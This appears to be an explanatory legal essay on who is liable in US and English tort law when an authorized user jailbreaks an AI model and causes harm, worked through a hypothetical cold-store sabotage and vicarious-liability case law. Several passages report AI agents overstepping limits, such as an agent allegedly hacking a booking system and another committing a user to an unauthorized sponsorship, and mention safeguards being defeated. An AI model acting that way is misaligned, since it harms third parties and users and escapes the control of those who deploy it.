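# Who is liable when an authorized user defeats an AI model's safeguards and causes harm

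## What happens when an authorized user defeats a safeguard, and who could be sued?

A large AI model is a general-purpose program that can explain a tax form, write software or, when it has access to other computers, operate them. Some uses cause harm, so the company that trains a model, the developer, builds in safeguards. These are any measures meant to stop harmful use, such as trained refusals, filters, monitoring, identity checks and account bans. Circumvention, commonly known as jailbreaking, means deliberately getting a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. When the person responsible is an authorized user, someone with valid permission to use the model, it is much less obvious whom the victim should sue than when that person broke in from outside.

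In the United States and England, who could be sued depends mainly on tort law, the rules under which people who suffer harm can claim money from whoever is responsible. American tort law is largely state law, and judges developed most of its principles case by case (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023). The states' rules are similar, but they may diverge on AI misuse. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that states already disagree about when a gun maker is liable for a shooting, and could disagree in the same way about when an AI developer is liable for misuse.

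### A spoiled cold store

Suppose a logistics firm buys access to a model through a cloud host, which runs the model on its servers, and the firm gives its staff accounts. One employee, using a valid account, gets around the safeguards and has the model shut down a cold store run by another company. That company's own stock, worth $10 million, spoils.

In version A, the employee attacks the store to win business for the firm, because the store's customers will need somewhere else to send their goods. In version B, the employee has a private grudge against the store's owner, and the firm stands to gain nothing. In both versions, no manager ordered the attack or knew of it, and the model, the safeguards and the damage are the same.

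Such a case is more plausible than it would have been a year ago. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December 2026 that two OpenAI models had beaten the hardest simulated network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had built. Testers also still find ways past the safeguards of leading models. AISI's experts had done so with every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, though some systems were taking them longer. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, still listed successful attempts against new models in November 2026.

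### Which safeguards each party controls

The owner of the cold store could sue four parties, the same four that Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* lists as possibly responsible for harm caused by an AI agent. Some of them have much more control over the safeguards than others.

| Party | In the example | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized user | The employee | Only whether to obey the rules of use |
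| Deploying firm | The logistics firm | Who gets an account, what the model can reach, staff rules, training and supervision |
| Cloud host | The company whose servers run the model | Filters on the platform, security of the platform, customers' access to it |
| Developer | The company that trained the model | Trained refusals and testing before release; monitoring, identity checks and account bans where it runs the service |

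A developer's control over how people use its model depends on whether it keeps the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Most of the strongest models are closed-source, which means users send requests through a web page or an API (a channel by which other software calls the model) while the company keeps the weights. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that this lets the developer watch for suspicious patterns of use, including attempts at circumvention, require proof of age or profession before opening certain capabilities, and cut customers off. Ramakrishnan calls these measures "decidedly imperfect" but thinks they give substantial protection.

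A cloud host takes over part of this work. Microsoft, which sells access to AI models through its cloud, divides the work into three layers in its customer guidance. At the platform layer, a safety system has to filter harmful instructions entering the model and harmful content leaving it. Microsoft supplies such systems with its own AI services. The application layer is the software through which staff use the model, and whoever builds it should inspect what passes to the model and to any connected tools and data. The usage layer covers identity and access controls, monitoring, acceptable-use policies and user education. Customers take on the least work when they buy a finished product and more when they build their own application on the platform.

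Some duties stay with the customer however it buys the service. According to Microsoft's companion page on assurance, these include usage policies, review processes, staff training, and control over identities and devices. Microsoft has an interest in how these duties are divided, and a court is not bound by its guidance, but the guidance could carry some weight as evidence. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow safety-oriented industry standards and customs as strong evidence of carelessness, so a logistics firm that handed out accounts without any policy or supervision would have to justify that.

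Unlike either technology company, the firm also knows the employee. It may know of the grudge, and it can see that a warehouse planner has no business examining another company's refrigeration controls. To the developer, the same session may look like ordinary security work.

### Intruders, accidents and altered models

In the cold-store case, the access controls worked as the firm intended, because it chose this person and issued the account. A victim may therefore have a claim against the firm as the person's employer. If an intruder had stolen a password instead, the victim would not ordinarily have that claim, because the intruder would not work for the firm. The dispute would then be about whether someone had failed to secure accounts or systems.

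Harm can also come from an authorized user who circumvents nothing. Axios describes a user in Australia who asked an AI agent for a place in a sold-out fitness class; the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped somebody else. The request was innocent, and the trouble lay in how the agent pursued it. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* is the fullest recent statement of how English private law applies to AI, but it concerns non-deliberate harms, so it does not cover an employee who means to ruin somebody's stock. According to Burges Salmon's summary, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, the Taskforce thinks negligence law adapts to AI without conceptual difficulty and that a careless user will probably be liable for foreseeable harm.

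Circumventing a safeguard leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, changes them and produces a derivative copy that may lack the original safeguards. If a customer fine-tunes through the developer's API, the developer can still monitor for this and withdraw access, but it cannot do so once it has posted the weights for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan describes open release as irreversible, because anyone with the file and a little technical skill can remove the safeguards.

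A victim of circumvention can argue that the developer supplied too weak a safeguard. If someone has altered the model, the developer can reply that it was no longer the model it released, and the victim may have to challenge the decision to release the weights. Axios raises the hardest mixed case, in which a business builds an agent on an open model running in somebody else's cloud and the agent harms another company. The developer may then have no live control over the model, while the host and the business have a great deal. The cold-store employee altered nothing, and others controlled the model throughout.

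### What a victim has to prove

The employee's own liability is straightforward because deliberately wrecking another company's goods is an intentional tort. The Congressional Research Service notes that people who commit intentional torts are more likely to face punitive damages, an extra sum awarded purely as punishment.

The usual claim against the other three is negligence, which means liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, and that the breach caused the claimant an injury the law recognizes.

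Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that everyone must take reasonable care to avoid harming other people or their property when their activities foreseeably put them at risk. This duty does not depend on a contract, so the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the cold store's owner never bought anything from it. Courts are much less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue, than for physical damage. Ten million dollars of spoiled food is property damage, so its owner would have an easier time bringing a claim than a shop that lost sales because its supplier's cold store was shut.

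Breach depends on whether the defendant acted as a reasonable company would have, so a single safeguard failure does not prove it. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a powerful system without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and without reasonably effective safeguards. A bad actor then uses the system to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They find it plausible that the developer is liable under existing law. But the example favors the victim by assuming that the company was careless and that its carelessness led to the harm. In the cold store case there were safeguards, and the owner would have to show that they fell short of what was reasonable.

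Causation requires that the harm would not have happened but for the breach, and that the connection is direct enough to make it fair for the defendant to pay, which lawyers call proximate cause. Both are difficult to establish here. A determined employee might have found another model, or another way in, if this safeguard had held. Someone else's deliberate wrong also stands between the developer's conduct and the spoiled stock. Peter Henderson, then a computer scientist at Stanford, observed in Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) that a developer could argue that bypassing the safeguards breaks the causal link. But Henderson was writing about harmful speech and assumed models that take no autonomous actions in the world, which does not describe a model that can shut down a refrigeration plant.

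Unlike negligence, strict liability does not depend on fault, so the defendant pays even if it took every care. One form covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, or keeping wild animals, and courts seldom add to the list. Another is product liability, under which a commercial seller pays for injury from a defective product without proof that it was careless, although van der Merwe and colleagues describe the doctrine as a mixture, with parts that look much like negligence. It is unsettled whether a model counts as a product. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that he also doubts courts will impose strict liability on AI makers as long as they see AI as socially useful. If that is right, the cold store's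 owner has to identify specific failings in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and good practice is not yet fully settled.

The two versions of the example differ on a separate idea, vicarious liability, which makes one person answer for another's wrong without any fault of their own, typically an employer for an employee. If a driver carelessly causes a crash in the company car while on company business, the company pays, however carefully it hired and trained the driver. It ordinarily does not pay for what employees do outside the scope of employment, the range of acts for which an employer must answer. The employee's motive may therefore decide whether the logistics firm owes $10 million. It makes far less difference to the developer's liability, because the developer's own conduct was the same in both versions.

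### Why victims look past the user

The person most clearly to blame is usually the one least able to pay. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof". The advice site WomensLaw's *If I win my case and get a money judgment* explains that this means there are no wages to garnish (divert to the creditor) and no bank account or tax refund to collect from. An employee who has sabotaged a stranger's business may be out of work or in prison by the time the court rules, and even one with a house and a good salary will not have $10 million to pay a judgment.

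American employment law takes its rule on masters and servants partly from seventeenth-century English common law. The rule, *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), can make an employer liable for harm an employee causes. VCU Pressbooks' *Negligence Torts* calls it a practical rule, since servants could rarely pay for even minor damage. AI widens the gap between the damage one person can do with a login and what that person can pay.

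Holding companies liable could also help prevent harm, because the companies that develop, host and deploy models are the ones able to take precautions. A judgment that nobody can collect does little to change what anyone does. Law professor Anat Lior told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, with a share for the companies that host and deploy models when their choices contributed to the harm.

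The owner of the cold store needs a legal ground to hold any defendant liable, however wealthy that defendant is. To hold the logistics firm liable, the owner must show either that the employee acted within the scope of employment or that the firm itself was careless, for example in issuing the account or ignoring a warning. To hold the cloud host or the developer liable, the owner must show that the company was careless or, if the court accepts that the model is a product, that the model was defective.

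## When does the employer of the user have to pay?

The cold store's owner can make the logistics firm pay without proving that the firm was careless, provided the employee acted within the scope of employment. The employee here is the person who typed the instructions. Whether the model itself could count as an employee is a separate question. For nearly two centuries, judges have disagreed about what the scope of employment covers. The definition a court uses rarely matters in accident cases, but it often determines who pays when the wrong is deliberate.

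### Detours and frolics

Lawyers call a minor departure from work a detour, for which the employer pays, and a complete departure a frolic, for which it does not. The term "frolic" comes from *Joel v Morison* (1834), in which an English servant carelessly driving his master's horse and cart hit a man on the highway and broke his leg. Case Judgments' *Joel v Morison (1834)* describes it as one of the earliest cases on vicarious liability. LawTeacher's *Joel v Morison* (2019) adds that the servant had turned off from his master's errand. The judge, Baron Parke, told the jury that the master would have to pay if the servant had gone out of his way while still on the master's business, but not if the servant was "on a frolic of his own". The jury found for the injured man.

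An employee who departs a long way from his orders may still be on a detour rather than a frolic. In *Williams v A and W Hemphill Ltd* (House of Lords, 1966), a lorry driver ignored his instructions, went far off his route and had an accident. Lord Pearson thought so large a deviation might well have been a frolic if the lorry had been empty. But it was carrying passengers whom it was the driver's job to deliver, so the trip never became entirely his own affair.

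Computer use gives judges much less evidence than driving does of whether an employee was working or on a frolic. An employee can switch from the firm's work to a private quarrel and back within a minute, at the same desk and through the same account. Courts therefore need another test, and American courts have two main candidates.

### Purpose or characteristic risk

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of the common law, chose the employee's purpose as the test. Under section 7.07 of its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or anything else subject to the employer's control. An act falls outside the scope when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve "any purpose of the employer". In the institute's illustration,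 a truck driver loses his temper with another motorist and shoots him from the cab. The shooting is outside the scope even though the driver is on duty and on his route.

This test is awkward because whether the victim can collect from the employer depends on what the employee was thinking, even though the victim's loss is the same either way. The employee is also usually the main witness on that point.

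The alternative comes from the Second Circuit's *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States* (1968). The Coast Guard had put its ship *Tamaroa* into a floating drydock in Brooklyn for an overhaul. As Petersen explains in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons, Inc. v. United States*, the contract gave the crew access to the ship but prohibited them from interfering with the yard's workers. Late one night, a seaman returning drunk from shore leave turned some wheels on the drydock wall. This opened valves that flooded the tanks on one side, and the ship slid off its blocks and fell against the wall. The yard's owner sued the government as the seaman's employer.

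The claim should have failed a purpose test, since the valves had nothing to do with the seaman's duties and flooding the dock did not benefit the Coast Guard. Judge Henry Friendly acknowledged this, but he set motive aside and held that an enterprise is liable for harm that is "characteristic of its activities". The government needed its crew to sleep aboard. Sailors come back from leave drunk, and they may well damage a drydock when they cross it at night. The claimant did not have to show that this particular act was foreseeable, as a claimant in negligence would.

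Friendly also wrote that the government would not have been liable if the seaman had burned down the bar where he had been drinking, because there he posed no greater danger than any other member of the public. The yard's case was stronger because no one had traced the act entirely to the seaman's personal life. Friendly did not base the result on the theory that liability makes employers more careful, because leaving the loss with the yard might equally have led the yard to put locks on the valves. *Bushey* is a federal decision, and state courts do not have to follow it.

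### Two employees who misused their access

The closest precedents for an employee who abuses a valid login involve personal data. The employer won in the UK Supreme Court case *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). Andrew Skelton, a senior auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning he had received in July 2013. That November, the company gave him payroll records for its roughly 126,000 employees to pass to its outside auditors, KPMG. He sent KPMG the records but also copied them to a personal USB stick. Eight weeks later, from home, he posted the details of 98,998 employees on a public file-sharing site, using an email account he had created to frame a co-worker. He went to prison, and 9,263 current and former employees sued Morrisons.

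English judges decide whether an employer is liable for an employee's wrong by asking whether it was so closely connected with acts the employer had authorized that they can fairly and properly treat it as done in the ordinary course of employment. They used to ask whether the employee had done an authorized job in an unauthorized way, a test from a 1907 textbook. That test did not work for cases such as *Lister v Hesley Hall* (2001), in which the warden of a school boarding house had sexually abused the children in his care.

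The trial judge and the Court of Appeal thought Skelton's leak met that test because Morrisons had handed him the data and everything after that was one unbroken chain of events. They also relied on an earlier case, *Mohamud* (2016), for the idea that motive is irrelevant. In that case, a petrol station attendant ordered a motorist to leave, followed him to his car and assaulted him, and the employer was held liable.

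The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed the lower courts. The judges held that a chain of cause and time was not enough to make the employer liable, and that *Mohamud* had not been meant to suggest otherwise. The attendant in *Mohamud* had at least claimed to be acting on his employer's business when he ordered the motorist off the premises. Skelton's job was to send the records to KPMG, not to publish them. Nicholls, in *No vicarious liability for a 'personal vendetta'*, highlights two further points from the judgment. An employer is not liable merely because the job gave someone the opportunity to do wrong, and it matters a great deal whether the employee was acting on the employer's business or for purely personal reasons.

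The employer lost in *Walgreen Co. v. Abigail E. Hinchy* (Indiana Court of Appeals, 2014). Audra Withers, a Walgreen pharmacist, learned that her partner had recently fathered a child with Abigail Hinchy, a customer, and might have exposed Withers to a sexually transmitted disease. During a shift, she looked up Hinchy's prescription record. The partner soon texted Hinchy about a printout of her birth-control refills, though Withers denied passing on any information. A jury set damages at $1.8 million and assigned 20% of the blame to the partner, leaving Walgreen and Withers jointly responsible for $1.44 million.

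Walgreen argued on appeal that no jury should have considered the question. The judges disagreed because so much of what Withers did was her normal work. Walgreen had authorized her to use the computer system, look up customers, review their prescriptions and print them out, and she did all this on duty and on company equipment. The judges distinguished a case in which a teacher pursued a relationship with a student, partly by email from a school laptop, because nothing he did toward the student for personal reasons resembled his job. The Indiana Lawyer's *$1.8M verdict against Walgreen for pharmacist's data breach stands* reported that the judges rejected Walgreen's arguments again on rehearing.

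Neither Skelton nor Withers meant to help their employer, so motive alone does not explain the two results. Part of the explanation is that Indiana and England treat motive differently. In Indiana, an employer is liable if the wrongful act either furthered its business to an appreciable extent or was incidental to conduct it authorized. In *Haley SoderVick v. Parkview Health System, Inc* (2020), the Indiana Court of Appeals majority treated motive as relevant only to the first test. An employer can therefore still be liable for an act done purely out of jealousy if the act was close enough to the employee's authorized work. In England, a purely personal motive counts heavily against the claim as a whole.

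The facts also differed, because Withers was at work doing what she did all day, though for a bad reason, while Skelton did something his job never involved, from home and weeks after he had finished the task. The Indiana appeal judges had to decide only whether a reasonable jury could find for Hinchy, whereas the British judges decided the question of scope themselves. *Hinchy* therefore does not establish that snooping is always within the scope of employment, even in Indiana.

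Later Indiana cases support this. An employer was not liable for a nurse who posted a woman's medical details on the blog of the woman's ex-boyfriend and said her only motive was revenge. Case Clips (2019), the Indiana court service's digest of appellate rulings, reports that a hospital also won without a trial after a registration clerk looked up a former patient. The *SoderVick* majority then sent a very similar claim to a jury, over a dissent that favored the 2019 ruling. The claimants in Skelton's case would have had a chance in Indiana because he copied the data at work during an assigned task, but the nurse's case would have counted against them. Hinchy would probably have lost in England.

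### Does a ban on circumvention protect the firm?

The logistics firm will almost certainly have a written rule against bypassing the model's safeguards, and it will argue that an employee who broke the rule was acting outside the job. This argument usually fails on its own. Employers forbid nearly every wrong their staff might commit, so if a prohibition were enough, they would rarely be vicariously liable.

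The Indiana Supreme Court gave two reasons for extending employer liability beyond authorized acts in *Cox v. Evansville Police Department* (2018), two cases in which on-duty police officers had sexually assaulted women. An employer benefits from the work it delegates, so it should bear some of the harm that work predictably brings. It can also reduce the harm, for example by choosing staff carefully and setting procedures, and liability gives it a reason to do so. The court concluded that the scope of employment can include acts the employer expressly forbids, and even malicious or criminal acts, if they arise "naturally or predictably" from the work. Friendly's reasoning in *Bushey* was similar. Case Clips (2020) reports a ruling that a state trooper who was speeding in his police car while off duty had not clearly left the scope of employment, although police policy forbade speeding.

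An employer's liability for an act it prohibited depends largely on the kind of prohibition. In *Canadian Pacific Railway Company v. Leonard Lockhart* (1942), a railway employee drove to a job in his own uninsured car, knowing that the company had banned the practice. The Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, held the company liable because the ban limited how he could travel and the trip was still company business. In *Iqbal v London Transport Executive* (1973), a bus conductor moved a bus in a garage and trapped a fellow conductor. The English Court of Appeal held that London Transport was not liable because it did not let conductors drive at all, so driving was outside his job.

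A rule against circumvention looks more like the railway's rule, because it tells staff how to use a tool that the firm wants them to use. Suppose the model wrongly refuses a routine stock query, a planner gets around the refusal, and the model then damages a supplier's database. The planner broke the rule while doing the firm's work, so the firm would probably pay. The cold-store employee could fall outside the scope of employment because the attack itself is nowhere near a planner's job. The circumvention adds little to that argument.

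A signed policy can help an employer avoid liability, but it may not be enough. In the Indiana Supreme Court's *Community Health Network, Inc. v. Heather McKenzie, et al* (2022), a medical-records coordinator involved in a family feud had looked up her relatives' and former relatives' files, against policies she had signed. The court said that breaking an agreed policy "weighs heavily" toward finding that she acted outside the scope of her employment, but that a jury could still find otherwise. The hospital controlled her access and let her open any patient's file, and there was evidence that she did not clearly understand her limits. She had also opened the records of more than 160 other patients over several months before an anonymous tip alerted the hospital.

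The Indiana Court of Appeals went further in *Alexa Harris v. Deaconess Hospital, Inc* (2024). A doctor had looked up the records of dozens of people who had never been his patients, including women he had met in bars, and he admitted knowing that it was wrong. The court still left it to a jury to decide whether he had acted within the scope of his employment, partly because the clinic had given him access to everyone's records and had failed to look into an early complaint about him. The rulings suggest that a written ban helps an employer most when the system enforces it. A court may see the logistics firm's ban on touching other companies' equipment as a limit on the planners' job if their accounts can't connect to that equipment, but as advice if the accounts can reach anything.

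### The cold store under each test

The likely results for version A (the attack meant to win the firm business) and version B (the private grudge) differ by test as follows.

| Test | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose (*Restatement*) | Firm probably pays | Firm does not pay |
| Characteristic risk (*Bushey*) | Firm may well pay | Doubtful |
| Incidental to the job, or furthers the business (Indiana) | Likely to reach a jury | Firm probably wins, unless access was wide and unsupervised |
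| Close connection (England) | Open | Firm does not pay |

In Version A, the owner has a good case under the purpose test because the employee intended to help the firm. A mixed motive would also be enough, since the judges in *SoderVick* accepted that an employer is liable for someone who acts partly in self-interest and partly for the business. The firm's best reply is that the *Restatement* also refers to assigned work and the employer's control, and nobody assigned sabotage to a warehouse planner. That reply is stronger for a planner than for a sales manager on commission. A message to a boss about the new customers, or a bonus tied to them, would help the owner a good deal.

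English judges would find version A harder. Skelton's actions gained Morrisons nothing, so his case does not settle what happens when an employee is trying to further the business. But even an employee who means to help the employer must have done something closely connected with authorized acts for the employer to be liable, and breaking into a competitor's refrigeration system is very different from scheduling deliveries. In *Andrew Chell v Tarmac Cement and Lime Limited*, a fitter hit two pellet targets with a hammer beside a contractor's ear as a joke and damaged his hearing. The English courts did not hold the fitter's employer liable, because the job had only given him the opportunity to play the joke.

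In version B, the purpose test and *Morrison* both clearly favor the firm, and only *Bushey* gives the owner much to argue. The seaman in *Bushey* had no wish to serve the Coast Guard either, and the owner could say that the firm gave its staff a powerful tool knowing that some people misuse such tools, much as the Coast Guard sent drunken sailors past the valves. But the Coast Guard's business brought its crew to that drydock every night, while the logistics firm's business never brought the planner near the cold store. A private grudge also falls squarely within Friendly's exception for personal life. The owner's argument would be stronger if the grudge had grown out of the work, for instance from a quarrel between the two companies over late deliveries. It would not work in England. *Vicarious liability in the UK Supreme Court and High Court of Australia* (Giliker, 2023) points out that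 *Morrison* treats policy factors such as enterprise risk as irrelevant to the ordinary close-connection test.

The Indiana approach is less predictable. The planner used the model as part of the job and through the firm's account, and the *Hinchy* jury could consider both kinds of fact. But attacking another company's machinery is unlike anything a planner does, whereas reading prescriptions is part of a pharmacist's job. The teacher's case shows that an act is not within the scope of employment just because it required the employer's equipment. The owner would probably need evidence like that in *McKenzie* and *Harris*, that accounts gave staff far more access than their jobs required and nobody checked how staff used them.

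### The firm's own carelessness

If the employee acted outside the scope of employment, the owner can still argue that the firm itself was careless in hiring, supervising or equipping him. The Indiana Court of Appeals (2016) described this as a way to hold an employer liable for such acts under section 317 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an older summary of tort law by the American Law Institute. Section 317 requires an employer to take reasonable care to stop an employee from intentionally harming others if the employee is on the employer's premises or using its property, and the employer knows, or has reason to know, that it can control him and needs to.

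The parties could dispute the property condition in an AI case because section 317 refers to a "chattel", meaning a movable thing. A company laptop plainly qualifies, but access to a model on somebody else's servers may not, so an employee who logged in from a personal computer at home might fall outside the section. A court might still find a general duty of care, but the owner could not rely on section 317, the most convenient authority.

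Knowledge is the harder condition to meet. A firm with no warning signs can be the victim of a dishonest employee, just as the cold store is. The trial judge in *Morrison* rejected every claim that the company was itself at fault, and the claim in *Chell* that the employer should have prevented the prank also failed. Both employers had put an ordinary person in an ordinary job. It would be different if the employee had threatened the store's owner in front of a manager, or if the firm had ignored an alert about the employee's sessions. In *Harris* the clinic did nothing about a former patient's complaint that the doctor had propositioned her on Facebook. An investigation would have revealed that he had been reading her records, and would probably have led the clinic to dismiss him much sooner.

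Negligent entrustment is a related claim that makes a supplier liable for giving a dangerous thing to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a visibly drunk friend. A model that can break into industrial controls plausibly counts as a dangerous thing. But issuing the same account to every planner in the company would not be enough, since the claim depends on what the firm knew about this planner. If the firm had known of his grudge and then given him a more capable model connected to outside networks, the owner would have a strong case.

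In Indiana the two kinds of claim are mutually exclusive, because vicarious liability requires an act within the scope of employment and negligent supervision requires one outside it. Claimants may plead both until scope is decided. Case Clips (2017) reports a decision about a Pizza Hut franchise. Under that decision, once an employer admits that the employee was acting within the scope of employment, claims of negligent hiring ordinarily drop out, so that the victim does not recover twice for one wrong. A firm with embarrassing records of ignored alerts might therefore prefer to admit scope and pay the damages to keep the records from the jury. In version B the firm would surely deny scope, and would then have to defend its supervision.

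A plaintiff can also win on scope of employment or supervision and still lose the case. In *McKenzie*, both questions could have gone to a jury, but the hospital was not liable. The patients had suffered only emotional distress, for which Indiana's negligence law allows damages only in narrow circumstances, and the disclosure had not reached a wide enough audience to support their privacy claim. A claim for ten million dollars of spoiled stock raises neither problem.

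### Customers and contractors

If the logistics firm had offered the model to its customers as a booking assistant, and a customer had got round the safeguards and shut down the store, the firm would not be vicariously liable to the owner. English courts first ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee or in a position closely analogous to one, and consider the connection between the wrong and the work only if so.

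The reasons in *Cox* explain why an employer can be vicariously liable for its staff, while a firm is generally not vicariously liable for its customers. An employer chooses its staff, assigns their tasks, can discipline them and benefits from their work. A firm does not direct its customers' work or profit from it in the same way. Customers use the service for their own ends, even when they have a valid account.

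It is harder to tell when a firm is liable for a contractor. On the same day as *Morrison*, the UK Supreme Court decided a case about a doctor who had examined job applicants for Barclays Bank, many of whom accused him of sexual assault. It held that the bank was not liable because the doctor was in business on his own account. A firm would probably not be liable for a freelance planner who had its login and several other clients. It might be liable for one who worked full time under its managers, whatever the contract called him.

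When the wrongdoer is a customer or an independent contractor, the owner has to prove that the firm itself was careless, for example by ignoring reports that a customer was attacking other companies through the service. This is usually harder than with an employee, because a firm knows less about its customers and has less control over them. The same applies to claims against the developer and the cloud host, because neither hired the planner.

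## Can the model itself be treated as the employee who strayed?

In version B of the cold-store case, the logistics firm is not vicariously liable because its employee acted on a private grudge. Some legal scholars propose treating the AI model as if it were an employee, so that whoever put it to work is liable for what it does. This would give the store's owner another basis for a claim. The human employee's grudge might then not matter, because the claim would rest on the conduct of the model that shut down the refrigeration. The owner could make the same claim if the user were a customer or a freelancer, for whose acts a firm is not ordinarily liable.

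The orthodox view is that a program is only a tool. The American Law Institute wrote in its commentary on section 1.04 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* that computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program that malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, has the same legal consequences for its user as any other faulty tool. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) also describes an AI system under current law as property that owes no duties and cannot be sued. On this view, the frolic test does not apply to the model, just as it would not apply to a company truck if the employee had used one to ram the cold store.

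Practicing lawyers do not expect this to change soon. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, in an analysis reported by the news site PYMNTS, thinks courts will ask whether the company or person that deployed an AI agent authorized its conduct. Even a claimant who uses the word "agent" may mean a company rather than its software. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) discusses Derek Mobley, a job applicant who sued the software vendor Workday as the "agent" of the employers that had rejected him.

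### The argument for an employer's liability

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) reasons that an AI system, like a penniless employee, can cause harm but cannot pay for it. Lior therefore wants the human or company behind the system, the principal, to pay as an employer would, without proof of fault. That would give the principal a reason to train and monitor the system better, use it less where it is dangerous, and buy insurance.

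A court would still have to decide who the principal is. It could choose whoever gave the system its task, or whoever could best monitor, supervise and guide it. Lior prefers the second test, control, and would apply it case by case. She expects the principal to be the designer or trainer more often while a technology is young, and the owner or operator more often once it is widespread. Where several parties share control, each would be liable for the whole loss. If a shopping mall's guard robot runs over a child, for example, the mall is probably the principal, but the robot's programmer shares the liability if they knew of the fault and did not update the software.

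The law professor Mihailis Diamantis reaches a similar conclusion out of concern that companies can reduce their liability by automating, because the rules assume that people do the work. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis 2022) proposes treating an algorithm as a company's employee when the company has substantial control over it and derives substantial benefit from it. The logistics firm might well meet both conditions, since it decides what the model can reach and profits from the planning. So might the developer, which trains the model and collects the fees. However, *Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis 2023) sets out criteria for any such scheme and concludes that most of the available ones fail them.

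Lior thinks an AI system cannot stray as a human employee can, because it has no private life outside the employer's control and everything it does serves somebody's ends. The danger she sees is "excessive loyalty", in which a system takes extreme measures to complete an assigned task. A principal could therefore never avoid liability by arguing that the system was on a frolic of its own. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, disagrees and would hold the deployer liable only for harm within the characteristic risk of the task, a test he takes from the *Bushey* drydock case. Harm from a self-driving car's bad driving would meet that test, but a passenger's death from fumes might not if the car had started its engine in a closed garage to recharge its battery.

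This disagreement could decide the cold store's case. If the firm is the principal, it is liable under Lior's rule whether its employee wanted new business or revenge. Under Huberman's rule, the owner would argue that a characteristic risk of deploying a general-purpose model is that people will talk it into harmful acts. AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested, which is good evidence for that. The firm would reply that it deployed a delivery planner, and that attacking refrigeration plants is not part of planning deliveries. Huberman also leaves open whether the deployer is the user or the company that made the system, so the owner could win on the scope of deployment and still not know which of them is liable.

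The ordinary purpose test would be even harder to apply, because it depends on what the employee meant to achieve. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, say that current AI agents do not have intentions in the way humans do. Ramakrishnan thinks the difficulty is overstated, at least for deliberate wrongs, because a system that can pursue ends has intentions in the sense the law needs, whether or not it is conscious.

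### Yao's three kinds of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) offers the most detailed adaptation of frolic and detour to AI. Yao borrows the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that people act together when their plans fit together and each adjusts to the other. Yao uses this idea to sort cases by how closely the system's steps matched what the person had set out to do, without claiming that an AI system shares plans in Bratman's full sense.

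| Interaction | Example | Existing rule it resembles | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use | A search query | Product defects and warnings | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning, person sets the goal | An agent books travel | Test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer if it left risky steps unchecked; the user who approved them |
| Joint planning, person follows advice | A lawyer files a brief citing cases that a chatbot invented | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | Divided, depending on whether the system showed its uncertainty |
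| Autonomous drift | A companion chatbot steers a conversation toward self-harm unprompted | Frolic and detour | The developer |

One of Yao's cases shows the boundary between joint planning and drift. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had not authorized this, but Yao does not call it drift, because the sponsorship was a means to the end he had chosen. Drift requires a new final aim that nobody presented to the user, or a step that no chain of subgoals connects to the user's goal.

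Yao would have courts examine the step that caused the harm and use the record to answer four questions. Had a person set an overall goal? Did a chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the system's stated capabilities and permissions? Did the system take a high-risk action, such as one that was irreversible or affected a third party, without asking for confirmation?

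A human employee on a frolic has to pay for the harm, but a program cannot. Yao would therefore free the user from liability and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design, because it built a system that could stray from its task without checking back. This is a product liability claim, so it works only where a court accepts that the model is a product.

The evidence would come mainly from the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, outputs, actions and approvals. The log would give judges much of the evidence they lack when a human employee strays at a desk. However, the companies most likely to be sued also keep the logs. Yao argues that courts should treat missing or selective logs as evidence of bad design and could shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled them. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against actual rulings, and that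 users may come to approve confirmation requests automatically.

### When the user causes the departure

In Yao's main examples, the system went further than its user wanted. In the cold-store case it did exactly what its user wanted, which none of Yao's cases covers, but the four questions still produce an answer. The log would show a human goal, to shut down the store, and an unbroken chain from that goal to the harm, so there was no drift to free the user from liability. The employee set the end and approved the means, which under Yao's contractor test points to the employee's own liability.

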